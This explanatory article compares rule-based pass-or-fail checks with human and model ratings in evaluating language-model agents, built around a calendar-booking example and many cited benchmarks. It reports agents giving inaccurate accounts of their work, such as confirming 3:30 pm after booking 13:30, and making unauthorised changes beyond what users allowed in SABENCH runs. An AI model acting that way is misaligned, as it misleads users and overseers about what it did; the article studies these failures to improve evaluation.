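# Pass-or-fail checks and human ratings in the evaluation of language model behaviour

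## What is the difference between checking behaviour by rule and having people rate it?

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots and assistants. It takes in and produces text, and many current models can also operate software such as a calendar or a database. Developers and outside testers test a model's behaviour by giving it tasks and grading what it does. One way to grade is a pass-or-fail check, a program that applies a fixed rule and always gives the same verdict on the same output. Another is a human rating, in which a person scores or labels the result, or picks the better of two. Increasingly, a second language model does the rating instead of a person.

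A rule-based check and a human rating can give opposite results on the same task. Suppose a user asks an assistant with calendar and email tools, "Please book Priya for Thursday at 3:30 pm". The assistant creates a calendar entry for Thursday at 13:30 and emails Priya an invitation, so she will arrive two hours early. It then replies that Priya is booked for Thursday at 3:30 pm and the invitation is on its way, and offers to add an agenda. A program compares the entry's start time with Thursday 15:30 and returns a fail. A person reads the reply, finds it clear and friendly, and gives it five out of five. Neither grader made a mistake, but the program checked only the calendar entry and the person read only the reply.

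### The parts of an evaluation

Most of the vocabulary for such tests appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. An evaluation is a test that gives a model an input and grades what the model does. It consists of test cases, each with a defined input and criteria for success. The request about Priya, together with a calendar in a known starting state, is one test case, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial's messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. A grader is whatever turns the transcript and outcome into a score, and one test case can have several graders.

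Terminology varies a little. *Best Practice* (2026) calls a test case a "test item" and notes that many people call a set of tasks a benchmark. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Transcript and outcome are the two terms beginners most often confuse. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the trial above, the transcript contains the words "3:30 pm", but the outcome is an entry at 13:30.

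Real agents do make this kind of mistake. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that inspects the state of applications after the agent has finished, describes a run in which the model Qwen3.5-Plus had to brief its user on competitors and put events in the calendar. The briefing was good, and the model avoided several traps in the data, including a competitor that existed only as a rumour. But it wrote the calendar details to a file and never created the events in Apple Calendar, so the run did not pass. A person who saw only the briefing would have had little reason to rate it poorly.

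*ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes meeting booking as one of its four domains. The agent has tools to check the calendar and to book, list and cancel meetings, and a program tests the end state against conditions specific to the task. Other checks also cover the transcript. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, has 53 hard rules on matters such as the order of events and whether the details submitted match the details confirmed. A trial passes this part of the grading only if it satisfies every rule that applies. For Priya, such a rule might require the assistant to check her calendar before changing it.

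### Programs, models and people as graders

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds and lists what each does well and badly.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug; verifies specific conditions | Brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form; lacks nuance; of limited use on subjective tasks |
| Language model | Flexible, scalable, sensitive to nuance; copes with open-ended tasks and free-form output | Verdicts can vary between runs; costs more than a program; needs calibration against people |
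| Person | The standard for quality; matches the judgement of expert users; serves to calibrate model graders | Expensive and slow; often requires many experts |

The word "automated" blurs the difference between the first two rows. The International Network defines automated evaluation as scoring without direct human judgement of each item, which includes both a program that compares two times and a model that grades a reply for politeness. Both are fast, but they have little else in common. It is fairly normal for the model to give a different verdict on the same reply the next day, whereas if the program's verdict on the same calendar entry changes, something has broken.

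In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) doubt that people set the standard for judging long records of an agent's work. The rater has to read the whole session and apply a rubric (a written list of criteria) that runs to several pages, which they call exhausting and error-prone. They acknowledge that this is an impression from small internal experiments. The objection is stronger for longer work, since rating a two-line reply about a meeting doesn't require so much reading.

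### Decision and presentation

Any reply to the request about Priya contains a decision and a presentation. The decision covers which time to enter, which Priya to invite if the company has two, and whether to ask before booking when she is already busy. The presentation is the tone, clarity and length of the message to the user. In the 13:30 trial, the assistant made a bad decision and presented it well. An assistant could also enter the meeting correctly but send a six-paragraph reply that doesn't mention the time until the fifth paragraph.

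*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is built around this split and tests the language model inside a telephone agent on 490 simulated calls. A program checks the tool calls, one model judge checks the call against rules specific to the case, and another rates the conversation without knowing the task. The graders are kept separate because a fluent transcript can sway the verdict on the action: "A polished apology can distract from a failed booking". Of the seven models tested, three scored within half a point of one another on the task but about 18 points apart on conversation, both out of 100.

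Specific behaviours explain that gap. GPT-5.2, one of the three models, made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything to the caller, who heard only silence. Another model wrote most of its Hindi in Latin letters, which a Hindi speech synthesiser cannot read out properly. Neither behaviour affected the task score. However, model judges supplied the conversation scores, and Mishra and colleagues, who work at a voice-AI company, have not yet compared those scores with human ratings. The count of silent tool calls is therefore firmer evidence than the 18-point difference.

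Systems that make good decisions also tend to treat users well. Podivilov and colleagues compared 15 coding systems and found a correlation of 0.66 between the share of fixed checks a system passed and how pleasant a model judge found it to work with. This link is substantial but accounts for less than half of the variation, so a capable agent may still treat users poorly, for example by going silent during a phone call.

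Programs mostly check an assistant's decisions and people mostly rate its presentation, but some decisions appear only in the wording of a reply. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 test cases drawn from business software, and in each one a program compares the final database with a target state. For 30 of them that comparison is not enough, so the benchmark adds a yes-or-no rubric for the reply. In one of these, the rubric checks whether the agent gave away a confidential hotel classification. Similarly, an assistant could book Priya at exactly 15:30 but tell her in the invitation that the user has a job interview at two, and a check of the calendar time would not catch the disclosure. Programs can also check some aspects of presentation that take no judgement, such as the number of words in a reply.

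### A deterministic grader and a variable model

Engineers call a pass-or-fail check deterministic because it always gives the same output the same verdict. The model being tested is usually not deterministic, because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, weighted by probability. The same request about Priya can therefore lead to a correct booking on one run and a wrong booking or a needless question on the next.

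Testers can reduce randomness by setting the temperature parameter to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely token every time. In practice, its output still varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations, with the same automated tests deciding every result. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs at temperature 0 varied no less. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and each then continued from different earlier text.

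If a team tests an assistant once, rewrites its instructions, tests it again and sees a gain of three points, the gain may therefore be random variation. The models in that experiment solved between roughly 16 and 64 per cent of the tasks. Scores can vary less for models that solve nearly all of them, so the exact spread will not apply to every system.

The variation looks starker in individual test cases. Podivilov and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 five times through 32 coding cases with unchanged checks. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. They chose a middling model to expose this variation, and some of it may have come from the second language model that played the user. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, reports an expense-claim task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10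 in its third, while a Gemini model rose from 0.10 to 0.70.

Consistent scores can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a check may give quite different runs the same score, in which case close agreement between repeats shows that the scorer is stable but not whether the agent behaves consistently. For example, an assistant passes whether it books 15:30 at once or first books 14:30, emails Priya, notices the error, moves the entry and emails her again.

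### False verdicts, reliability and validity

Graders make two kinds of error. In a false pass, the grader accepts behaviour that was wrong, as the rater did with the 13:30 booking. A program that checks only the start time will also pass an entry that invites the wrong Priya. In a false fail, the grader rejects behaviour that was acceptable. A program that looks for the text "15:30" might fail a correct booking because the calendar stores the time in another time zone. A rater might mistake a terse reply for an unhelpful one and mark the whole trial down.

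People sometimes disagree about whether a verdict is false. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking case by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic regards the model's solution as better for the user, but an airline might agree with the grader. Anthropic says that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a good test case. The request about Priya does not yet meet that standard, because if she already has a meeting at 15:30, one office manager would want the assistant to book anyway and another would want it to ask. The test's author has to decide which behaviour should pass before a grader's verdict can be right or wrong.

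Reliability and validity, two older ideas from educational testing, describe how good a grader is overall. Reliability is how consistently repeated grading of the same output gives the same result. Validity is how well the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run writing assessments for schools, illustrate the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will all give the same score, so the marking is highly reliable, but the score is little guide to how well the pupil writes. They also imagine an automated marker that measures only the length of an essay, which would be perfectly repeatable but almost meaningless. Reliability is still worth having. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the standard view that reliability is necessary for high validity but does not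 guarantee it.

A pass-or-fail check run by a program is reliable because it applies the same rule every time. The program that reads Priya's calendar entry will always give the same result for the same entry, but this is no evidence that it checks the right thing. People are less consistent. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people comparing children's creative writing agree on the better piece about 85 per cent of the time. However, these raters are at least attending to the quality of the writing.

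"Reliability" has a second meaning in this field. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, uses the word to mean that an agent behaves the same way from run to run, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it does. A perfectly reliable grader can record the behaviour of an unreliable agent, as in the 16 coding cases with mixed results.

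Validity also depends on what someone means to conclude. Checking the entered time against 15:30 is a valid way to measure whether the assistant enters the right time, but a poor way to measure whether it is a good assistant. People are tempted to use the time check to judge the assistant as a whole because it is convenient. The International Network warns that automating grading pushes testers towards qualities that a machine can easily score, and it advises them to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That advice assumes the human judgements are sound, but they need checking too, since one rater gave five out of five to a booking at the wrong hour. For a given behaviour, when is a fixed rule more accurate than a person's rating, and how often is each wrong?

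## Which behaviours can be given a pass-or-fail check?

A fixed rule can be more accurate than a person's rating only if there is something definite for it to get right. A request to book Priya for Thursday at 3:30 pm meets that standard and a request to be tactful mostly doesn't, but plenty of ordinary requests lie somewhere between. A behaviour suits a pass-or-fail check when four conditions hold:

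1. The request and its context fix which outcomes are acceptable.
2. The test's author can write that set of outcomes down before seeing any answer.
3. The facts that decide the verdict appear somewhere a program can read.
4. Two competent people applying the rule would reach the same verdict.

### Why each condition matters

A task can be given a pass-or-fail check only if the request determines which outcomes are acceptable, though there can be many of them. In *EgoUseBench*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping and bookmarking tasks on simulated websites, along with video of what the user was looking at. Each task has a set of acceptable final states, and a trial passes if the final cart or saved list matches any of them, regardless of the steps the agent took.

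*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) measures how far a request determines the right output. The measure is the ratio R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y), where X is the request with its visible context and Y is the right output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before the request is read, and the mutual information I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. R* equals 1 when the request fully determines the right output. For example, if a firm has eight people and each first name is shared by two of them, a user who gives only a first name could mean either person. When the user is equally likely to want any of the eight, identifying the right one takes 3 bits of information and the first name supplies 2, so R* is 2/3.

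Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part that more context would remove and a subjective part that would remain because the right answer depends on taste or culture. In the firm of eight, a surname would remove the whole shortfall. Majumdar derives R* as a ceiling on what any model can achieve, but it also matters for grading. If a request fits two Johns and the test accepts only one, whether a model passes depends on luck.

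Whoever writes a check should set its rule before reading the answers, because they could otherwise bend the rule to fit the answers, perhaps without noticing. The machine-learning writer Raschka accepts checks that ignore capital letters or stray spaces, provided that these allowances are based on the task and not on the model's mistakes. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a language model writes the checks, bars that model from working from a remembered solution. This seems wise, since a solution is only one of the acceptable outcomes and a check copied from it may reject the others.

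A program also needs access to the relevant facts to check a rule. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated office tasks, therefore pairs each requirement with a success condition and the observable evidence for it. Testers can misjudge whether the evidence exists. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduling assistant that turns preferences into code. One component first decides whether the available data can support the preference. For "Meet in a conference room", the correct answer is no, because the system has no access to room bookings. GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now very old models, made this decision correctly about 80 per cent of the time at best.

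Anthropic's test of a good task, the two-experts condition, catches faults that the task's author has missed. Chen and colleagues had two independent reviewers check 40 of their benchmark's tasks for whether the video supported the request and whether the list of acceptable answers was right. Both reviewers accepted 36 of the tasks (90 per cent), but at least one objected to each of the other four, even though Chen and colleagues had already screened the benchmark for these problems.

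However, agreement between experts isn't enough for a pass-or-fail check when the request is indefinite, because the experts may agree only by following a shared convention. O'Hara, Wiebe and Payne (2018) wrote a manual, *Instructions for Temporal Annotation of Scheduling Dialogs*, for people who label the times mentioned in conversations. They note that some people take "Let's meet in the afternoon" to mean that the whole meeting must fit into the afternoon. For consistency, they ask all labellers to record an afternoon start and leave the end open. Two labellers who follow the manual will agree, even if the speaker meant that the meeting must also end in the afternoon.

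In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives a different list of five properties that make it easy to train a model on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Training needs many quick verdicts. In evaluation, speed and ranking are useful but not necessary, so a check that takes an hour to run can still be used.

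### Five requests, from clear to unclear

| Request | What is missing | What a program can still check |
|---|---|---|
| "Book 3:30 on Thursday" | Nothing, given the date and normal office hours | The day and start time |
| "Any half hour when both are free" | Nothing, if "free" means free on the calendar | The length, and any clash with existing entries |
| "Thursday afternoon, not too late" | A definite limit, so experts may disagree near it | The day, the afternoon, and times far from the limit |
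| "Meet with John", in a firm with two Johns | Which John | Whether the assistant booked either John before getting an answer |
| "Turn the invitation down without offending" | A definite set of replies, a record of offence, and agreement between experts | Whether the assistant declined, and whom it told |

Even the clearest of these relies on context. O'Hara and colleagues tell their labellers to ask whether the alternative reading would surprise them. By that test, a meeting "at two" is in the afternoon and 3:30 means 15:30, but "at eight" is ambiguous because it could be morning or evening.

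A check on duration is easier to get wrong. In a diary study of 114 meetings at a large technology company, Lawless and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the opening requests gave no duration. A check that requires a 30-minute entry would fail an assistant that booked an hour, even if the user never mentioned length. Anthropic describes the same fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks, where an agent could fail for not saving a script in a location that the task had never specified. The meeting test can avoid this by checking only the start time, or the assistant's instructions can set a default length.

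A program can check an assistant's answer to a request such as "any half hour when both are free", even though dozens of answers may be right, because each preference becomes a function that returns true or false for a proposed time. But the check can establish only that both calendars were empty, and participants in the diary study listed many things that their calendars left out, including planned days off, colleagues' real working hours, and whether a block of time was a meeting or just time set aside for work. The check is still a fair test of the assistant, which had the same calendars to go on, but a booking that passes may still annoy a user who forgot to enter the school run.

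The request "not too late" is itself vague. *TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark on expressions of time, calls a word vague when it has borderline cases in which ordinary speakers cannot say for certain whether it applies. A program can pass 13:00, fail 17:55 and send 16:30 to a person. Whoever writes the check could also get a cut-off from a survey. *TRAVELER* describes one in which native English speakers rated how well words such as "recently" fitted events at different distances in the past. A similar survey on "late" would give a defensible cut-off for office workers in general, but this user may have a train at five, or may have no limit in mind yet. Lawless and colleagues draw on psychological research in which people form preferences as they choose, and the ten people who tried their assistant did the same as they looked at suggested times.

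#### Two Johns

An ambiguous request, such as one to meet with John when there is more than one possible John, can be given a pass-or-fail check if asking which one is meant counts as the acceptable outcome. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) uses this rule. It treats an instruction as ambiguous if more than one candidate remains plausible after the agent has used all the context. The agent then passes if it asks and fails if it acts on any candidate. The paper also counts how often an agent asks when the request was clear.

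Checking only the final state would not show whether an agent had resolved an ambiguous request before acting on it. Chen and colleagues included tasks in which the user's words fitted several objects in view, and reviewed all 78 trials that four models passed on these tasks. In 69 of them, the agent made its choice while at least two readings were still open. In only three had it first asked and received an answer. The trials passed because the final state was acceptable, and a user would see nothing wrong until the agent guessed incorrectly.

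Test authors also have to decide when it is reasonable for a model to ask a clarifying question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark on such questions, discards cases where one meaning is by far the most likely or where the answer would be the same either way. For example, if one John is the user's manager, whom she meets every Thursday, and the other works in a warehouse abroad, most people would book the manager. Boone (2026), in *Building AI You Can Trust With Your Time*, reports that the scheduling company Clockwise wants its assistant to work out who John is when there is only one and to ask when there are several Sams. The company has people score the more ambiguous requests.

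Suresh Babu and Indukuri's results show that the rate of needless questions depends heavily on how they are counted. They ran 60 tasks on five models with six methods. Four of the methods forced the agent to act, so their near-total failure on truly ambiguous requests is weak evidence about the models. A more cautious method, which let the agent hold back when unsure, never acted on the wrong person or object. But it acted correctly or asked appropriately in only 40 per cent of runs, compared with 74 per cent for acting directly. The published rates imply that in the other 60 per cent it held back although the request had a findable answer. The reported rate of needless questions was still zero, because they counted such questions only on tasks they had marked as unambiguous, and left out tasks where similar names or dates made the answer harder to find.

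#### Declining without offence

Calendar and mailbox records don't show whether a message offended its reader. More context, such as whether the host and the user are old friends, would help a little, but two sensible people with all of that context could still disagree about whether a blunt one-line refusal is offensive. Offence therefore falls within Majumdar's subjective remainder, and Clockwise also leaves tone for people to judge. A program can confirm that the assistant marked the invitation as declined, replied to the right host, and left out the private reason for declining if that reason is a known name or phrase.

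### Forcing a format

A tester can sometimes make a behaviour checkable by forcing it into a format. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) does this for clarifying questions. The agent has one tool for asking and another for answering, must end every turn with a tool call, and may not reply in plain text. A program then only has to check which tool the agent called. Without such a format, identifying a clarifying question takes some interpretation. In the first trial with Priya, the assistant offered to add an agenda, and a program that looked for a question mark might have counted that as asking for clarification. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing details, used GPT-5.5 to identify the real requests for information, and its authors audited the results.

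The test now partly measures whether the assistant follows the format, so an assistant that writes "Which John do you mean?" as an ordinary message fails despite doing the right thing. One version of the instructions in *When Search Agents Should Ask* also tells the agent to ask when there are several candidates. A pass under that version shows that the agent can follow this advice, but not that it would have asked without it. If the finished product has an ask button, following the format is part of the job. Otherwise, the tester should at least count format failures separately from bad decisions.

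Choosing a format that is easy to check can also narrow the behaviour being tested. According to *ARE* (2025), the people who wrote scenarios for Gaia2, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, had to keep the agent's messages short, easy to parse and neutral in tone to make automatic checking easier. That is reasonable for a test of calendar operations, but the same restrictions would remove most of what a test of tactful refusals is meant to measure.

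A less restrictive option is to let the assistant write freely and have a second model extract the part to be checked. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the second model copies the answer out of the reply without seeing the target, and a program compares the two, accepting 2/3 where the target is 4/6. The paper uses this method only for criteria whose target value can be stated explicitly, and "without offending" has no such value. If a tester made the assistant fill in a field marked "offensive: yes or no", a program could read the answer perfectly, but the answer would be only the assistant's opinion of its own message.

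### The human judgement inside a rule

Every pass-or-fail rule contains a human judgement. Chen and colleagues had to decide how closely a product must match the one in the video, and Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, had to decide how late an action can be and still count as on time. A check still differs from a rating because whoever writes it makes that judgement once, openly, and before seeing the outputs it will grade.

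A written rule keeps the grading consistent and lets other people read and dispute it. Lawless and colleagues had a second engineer check every reference function that the first had written. This is practical for a short piece of code but much harder for someone's impression of a conversation.

A pass-or-fail check can run as written and still give a different result from the one intended by the person who asked for it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which nine developers graded a model's outputs while a tool turned their criteria into checks. The model had to extract names from tweets, and all nine developers wanted a rule against hashtags. One wanted a name written as #Nike left out entirely, while another wanted it returned as "Nike", without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character, and its results matched only one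 developer's grades.

The same developers often couldn't state their criteria until they had seen some outputs. That seems to be a reason not to write the rule in advance, but some of their changes look like lowered standards. Two developers had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then saw the outputs and decided it was enough for most of them to be. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts and raises the question of whether people are refining their standards or merely fitting them to the outputs. A sensible compromise is to draft the rule, try it on a pilot batch, revise it, and then freeze it before the trials that count, so that no answer it will grade has influenced it.

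A fixed rule also becomes outdated as people's standards change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tuned a system that generates research ideas to people's ratings at one moment, then had the same people rate some unchanged ideas again later to subtract each person's shift in standards. An ordinary check has no such correction. If an office gradually stops holding meetings after 16:00, the check will keep passing meetings at 16:30 until somebody edits it.

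### When a partial check is worth having

Most partial checks test for something necessary but not sufficient. An assistant that never declined the invitation has failed, however gracious its message, but one that declined may still have insulted the host. A fail is therefore close to final, so raters need to read only the messages that pass.

Gaia2 gives some evidence for splitting the grading between exact checks and a model. Its grader requires an exact match on rigid fields such as identifiers and has a model grade free text against a rubric. On 450 hand-labelled runs, it agreed with the human labels 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model judging alone. When the model judging alone passed a run, it was right only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the combined grader. Gaia2's messages were short and neutral, which probably made the free text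 easier to grade than it would be in ordinary use.

How strict a partial check should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the user would accept a 16:30 booking with probability *p*, and a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail. Passing the booking then has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*) and failing it has an expected loss of *p*, so the check should pass it only if *p* is above 0.8. If a false fail is four times as bad as a false pass, the threshold falls to 0.2.

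How strict an evaluation should be depends partly on how much harm the action could do. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate reading the wrong document as low risk, sending something to the wrong person as high, and deleting or cancelling the wrong item as critical. An evaluation might reasonably be strict about emailing the wrong John and relaxed about a private calendar entry that the user can move. *Cowork-Gym* caps the total score of a trial that breaks one of its "red-line" constraints, so good work elsewhere cannot make up for the violation.

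False fails matter more when the check runs in a live product. *Who Validates the Validators?* notes that a failed check may cause the system to run the model again, which delays the reply needlessly if the first answer was fine. The tool in that study limited the false-fail rate to 20 per cent for all criteria, but one developer wanted to set a separate limit for each, because some failures are tolerable while other criteria "must absolutely pass".

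A partial check is of little use if it tests the part that never goes wrong. In the 1,800 runs by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, the agents never chose the wrong tool, so a check on tool choice would have found no faults. Yet the methods that had to act reached the wrong person, document or event in about a quarter of their runs. Checking that the assistant declined the invitation could be equally uninformative if every assistant under test declines and they differ only in what they write to the host.

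## How is a pass-or-fail check built?

The request to book Priya for Thursday at 3:30 pm suits a pass-or-fail check, but the most obvious check passes some bad responses and fails some good ones. A good check takes about four versions to write. Every version here grades the same test case, in which the office is in New York, Thursday is 10 December 2026, and Priya and the user are both free at that time.

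### From the reply to the calendar

The simplest check searches the assistant's reply for the text "3:30 pm". It fails an assistant that books the right time and replies "Priya is booked for 15:30", and it passes one that replies "I can't do 3:30 pm, so I booked 4". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn of both faults in a checklist for people who write tests of agents, published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A text match should accept other wordings of the same answer, and it should allow for words such as "not".

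The second version converts all times in the reply to minutes after midnight before comparing them, so "3:30 pm", "15:30" and "half past three in the afternoon" all become 930. This prevents false fails over wording if the converter can parse the form the assistant used. But "I can't do 3:30 pm, so I booked 4" still passes, because 930 is one of the times in it. So does the reply from the assistant that told the user 3:30 pm but made the entry at 13:30.

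The third version checks the start time of the calendar entry, not the reply, so it has to account for time zones. Many calendars store times in UTC, the international reference time. New York is five hours behind UTC in December, so a correct entry may read 20:30. A program that compared only the digits would fail that entry and pass one stored as 15:30 UTC, which the user would see as 10:30 in the morning. The check should therefore convert both times to the same zone before comparing them. Its author should also record the zone by name, since New York is only four hours behind UTC in summer.

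Authors also have to decide how closely an answer must match the expected value. A start time should match to the minute, because the user named the minute. For other values, requiring an exact match can be too strict. Anthropic found a grader that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong.

### Side effects and the final message

A check of the start time alone would pass an assistant that booked Priya correctly and deleted the user's dentist appointment. It would also pass one that booked 15:30 and told the user 2:30. The fourth version therefore compares the whole calendar before and after the trial, and looks for the booked time in the reply:

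```
wanted  = moment("10 December 2026, 15:30", zone = "New York")

added   = entries in calendar_after  that are not in calendar_before
removed = entries in calendar_before that are not in calendar_after

pass if removed is empty
    and added contains exactly one entry
    and that entry starts at wanted
    and that entry's only guest is Priya
    and times_stated(reply) includes 15:30
otherwise fail
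```

If the assistant edits an existing entry, the program counts the old version as removed and the new one as added, so it also catches an assistant that moves somebody else's meeting. The comparison has to leave out fields that the calendar software fills in automatically, such as the time of the last change. Otherwise it could report a difference when the assistant has done nothing wrong.

The table gives the verdict of each version on seven trials.

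| Reply | Calendar afterwards | Exact text | Normalised time | Start of entry | Full check | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Booked for 3:30 pm" | Priya at 15:30 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "Booked for 15:30" | Priya at 15:30 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "I can't do 3:30 pm, so I booked 4" | Priya at 16:00 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| "Booked for 3:30 pm" | Priya at 13:30 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
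| "Booked for 3:30 pm" | Priya at 15:30, dentist deleted | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| "Booked for 2:30 pm" | Priya at 15:30 | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| "Sorry, I couldn't book 3:30 pm" | Priya at 15:30 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The full check still gets the last trial wrong because it checks the reply by matching text. A rule against "couldn't" would catch this case, but it would also fail a reply like "I couldn't find a room, but Priya is booked for 3:30 pm". A tester who cares about such replies probably needs a person or a model to read them.

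Several benchmarks compare complete states in this way. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases, including a calendar of 300 events, and sets 690 tasks. For each task, a function works out what all five databases should contain at the end, and the agent passes if the actual contents match, whatever route it took. In one example, the agent tries to add a task to a board called "Front End", learns from the error message that the name is "Front end", tries again and passes. A check that required a fixed list of tool calls would have failed it. Anthropic also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers hadn't thought of.

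Comparing complete states also separates harmless failures from harmful ones. GPT-4, the best model in that 2024 experiment, completed 65 per cent of the calendar tasks. In another 22 per cent it changed the databases in a way that didn't match the expected result, and in the remaining 13 per cent or so it failed without changing anything. A user would much prefer a missing meeting to an invitation sent to the wrong person.

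Because a comparison of final states misses a wrong booking that the agent later corrects, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) works from the log of tool calls. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. The program computes

*D* = *W* \ (*A* ∪ *B*),

where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A* the set the user authorised and *B* a small set of routine bookkeeping changes. *D* is whatever is left of *W* after removing *A* and *B*, and the trial is clean if *D* is empty. This doesn't conflict with the advice to leave the path open, because the list limits what the agent may change and says nothing about the order in which it works.

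Eleven models ran each task once. They reached the goal in 89 per cent of runs, and 12.8 per cent of those successful runs also included an unauthorised change. The ambiguous tasks somewhat inflate the 12.8 per cent figure because they have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal, and any change counts as unauthorised. On the 156 unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1 per cent, which still matters for an assistant that makes dozens of changes a day.

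Some of SABENCH's choices about what the user has authorised are debatable. When a user asks to move a review that includes outside partners, the benchmark counts sending the partners new invitations as unauthorised, though many users would expect them. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the overall rate from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent of all runs. For the request about Priya, the author should probably authorise one invitation to her, since it's hard to book someone without telling them.

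Checking the goal alone can also make a safer agent look worse. In a smaller experiment on 115 tasks, a policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but it also lowered their rate of reaching the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. A test without the list of authorised changes would have shown the lower success rate but not the drop in unauthorised changes.

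The best-known benchmark that checks both the database and the message is τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the score of a trial as

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>.

A trial passes only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The customer wants to know how much each option would save and, if only one is possible, will settle for the one that saves more. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

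Yao and colleagues say that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent could process the return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that most tasks leave the checks on communication out of the main score, so in practice the benchmark is often less strict than the formula suggests. An agent that made the right change but told the customer the wrong amount could pass, like the assistant that booked 15:30 and told the user 2:30.

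Other benchmarks put more weight on what should not happen. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares related tests, including AppWorld, which tests for unintended changes, and ToolSandbox, which specifies forbidden events as well as the milestones an agent should reach. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports differences field by field, including duplicate records. If an assistant books Priya twice at 15:30, the correct time, a check that looks only for an entry at that time would miss the duplicate.

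### Instructions about the text itself

Some instructions concern the reply itself, so a program has to check the reply's text instead of a calendar entry. A user might want a confirmation of at most 40 words, or one that ends with a set phrase. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions.

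IFEval scores every reply twice to allow for variation in wording. The strict score applies the check to the reply as it stands. In one example, the reply has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and a model ends with those words in bold type. The asterisks that mark the bold text break the match, so the reply fails. The loose score applies the check to eight versions of the reply, and the reply passes if any version does. The versions come from every combination of three optional changes: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. Removing the first line allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", and removing the last allows for a closing such as "Hope it helps."

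Loose scoring removes some false fails but adds some false passes. Suppose the limit is 40 words and the assistant writes an invitation of three lines with 15 words each. Strict scoring fails it at 45 words, but loose scoring removes a line and passes it at 30, even though all three lines are part of the invitation. Zhou and colleagues foresaw this problem and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. GPT-4 was judged to have followed every instruction in 77 per cent of prompts under strict scoring and 79 per cent under loose scoring. For a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 43 and 47 per cent. Someone would have to read the replies that passed only under loose scoring to find out how many deserved to pass.

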